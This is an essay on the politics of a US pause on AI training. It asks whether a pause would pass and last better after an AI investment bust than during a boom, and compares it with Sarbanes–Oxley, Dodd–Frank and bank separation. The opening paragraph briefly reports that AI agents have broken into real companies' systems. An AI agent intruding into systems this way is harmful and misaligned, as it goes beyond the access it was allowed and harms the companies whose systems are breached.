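Many people think AI itself needs limits, which was not true of radio or the internet. Members of Congress have already written bills, laboratory leaders have asked for rules, and AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. Lawmakers could attach limits on training to a financial bill that Congress was determined to pass, as they hoped to attach chip restrictions to the defense bill.

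The history of Sarbanes–Oxley suggests that this would take more than a fall in share prices. The Nasdaq had been falling for two years before WorldCom's fraud made the law urgent, and the fraud largely determined what the law covered. A crash caused by overbuilding would similarly draw Congress's attention to finance. A serious AI accident during the slump could draw its attention to AI, at a time when the industry had less wealth to lose and fewer admirers.

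The timing of a bust would matter too. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate from January 2027 and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 11 to reach the two-thirds needed to override a veto from Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. A strict law might have to wait for his successor, as the laws of 1933 waited for Roosevelt, and by then demand for AI could have returned.

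### Which comes first

People would blame a pause imposed during a boom for almost any fall that followed, even one that was coming anyway. Suppose AI companies are worth $37 trillion during a boom. Without a pause, investors would eventually value them at $25 trillion, and with a pause they would be worth $21 trillion, whenever it began. A pause imposed during the boom would be blamed for the whole $16 trillion fall, though $12 trillion of it would have happened without the pause.

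| | Value just before the pause | Value after | Loss that voters see | Loss due to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause during the boom | $37 trillion | $21 trillion | $16 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Pause after the bust | $25 trillion | $21 trillion | $4 trillion | $4 trillion |

The pause does the same damage in either order, but voters see a loss four times as large in the first. An opponent could campaign to reverse a $16 trillion loss, although lifting the pause would restore only a quarter of it. A government that wants its pause to survive an election therefore has a strong reason to prefer the second order.

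The advantage would shrink as the slump continued. After two or three years of high unemployment, opponents could blame the pause for the lack of a recovery, and its supporters would struggle to prove what would have happened without it. Supporters could point out that lenders had stopped funding AI before the law passed, but that argument would weaken as other industries recovered.

It may be unclear whether a bust or a pause came first, because investors react to a pause before it begins. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% after the midterms, although no new limit had become law. The Business Times names the Democrats' gains, circular financing and the crisis at Nvidia as causes of November's fall. If prices had kept falling, Republicans could have blamed the Democrats' plans, and Democrats could have blamed reckless finance.

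Waiting for a bust would also be risky for anyone who thinks a pause is urgent. A bust might not come for years, and laboratories would keep building more capable models in the meantime. Supporters of a pause could have a bill ready for a bust, but they could not count on one happening before the models became dangerous.

### Whether a rule made in a slump would last

A limit on training could pass easily in a slump because it might not restrict anyone yet. Suppose a law forbids training runs larger than the largest one before the bust. If budgets halve and chips improve by 40% a year, as in the earlier example, the largest run a company could fund would be 70% of the legal limit after one year, 98% after two and 137% after three. The law would start to restrict training in the third year even if budgets stayed low, and sooner if they recovered.

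Those two years would give a regulator time to hire inspectors and test its methods before the companies had much reason to fight. But as laboratories' own methods improved, they could build more capable models within the same limit, so the regulator would have to lower the limit to hold capabilities steady. It might need to do so just as investors returned and the companies had money to resist.

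Earlier laws have a fairly encouraging record. The separation of commercial and investment banking lasted 66 years, though regulators had weakened it well before the end. Congress amended Dodd–Frank in 2018, eight years after it passed and under a new president, but left most of it in place. A training cap with that record would count as a lasting pause. But banks and technology companies could still grow under those laws, while a training cap would block much of the growth that AI investors want. The fuel-economy program may be a better comparison, since it limited what carmakers could sell. It survived its first phase, but in 2020 the first Trump administration weakened the standards for later years.

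Rules seem to last longer when many people would notice losing them. Deposit insurance, which protects the savings of millions of people, has survived since 1933. The barriers between types of bank did not survive, as they had few defenders outside politics and a powerful industry opposed them. A training cap would have a similar weakness, because nobody can see the disaster it may have prevented. A government could give voters a more visible stake in the cap by taxing existing AI services and paying the money to households, provided that repealing the cap would also end the payments.

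Independent funding can help a regulator survive, but it does not guarantee its survival. Dodd–Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress could not defund it through the yearly budget. The Supreme Court upheld this funding in 2024. But in 2025, the Trump administration stopped most of the bureau's work, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half.

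How long a pause lasts may also depend on the reason written into the law. A cap that Congress justified as protection for investors would look unnecessary once share prices recovered, while one based on specific dangers would still have a purpose as long as those dangers remained. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive levels of capability. Investors might accept such a rule more readily than an open-ended ban, because companies could proceed by meeting its requirements rather than waiting for repeal. The rule would create a lasting pause only if the required safeguards took years to develop, and companies that stood to earn billions by meeting the requirements would press hard for easy ones.
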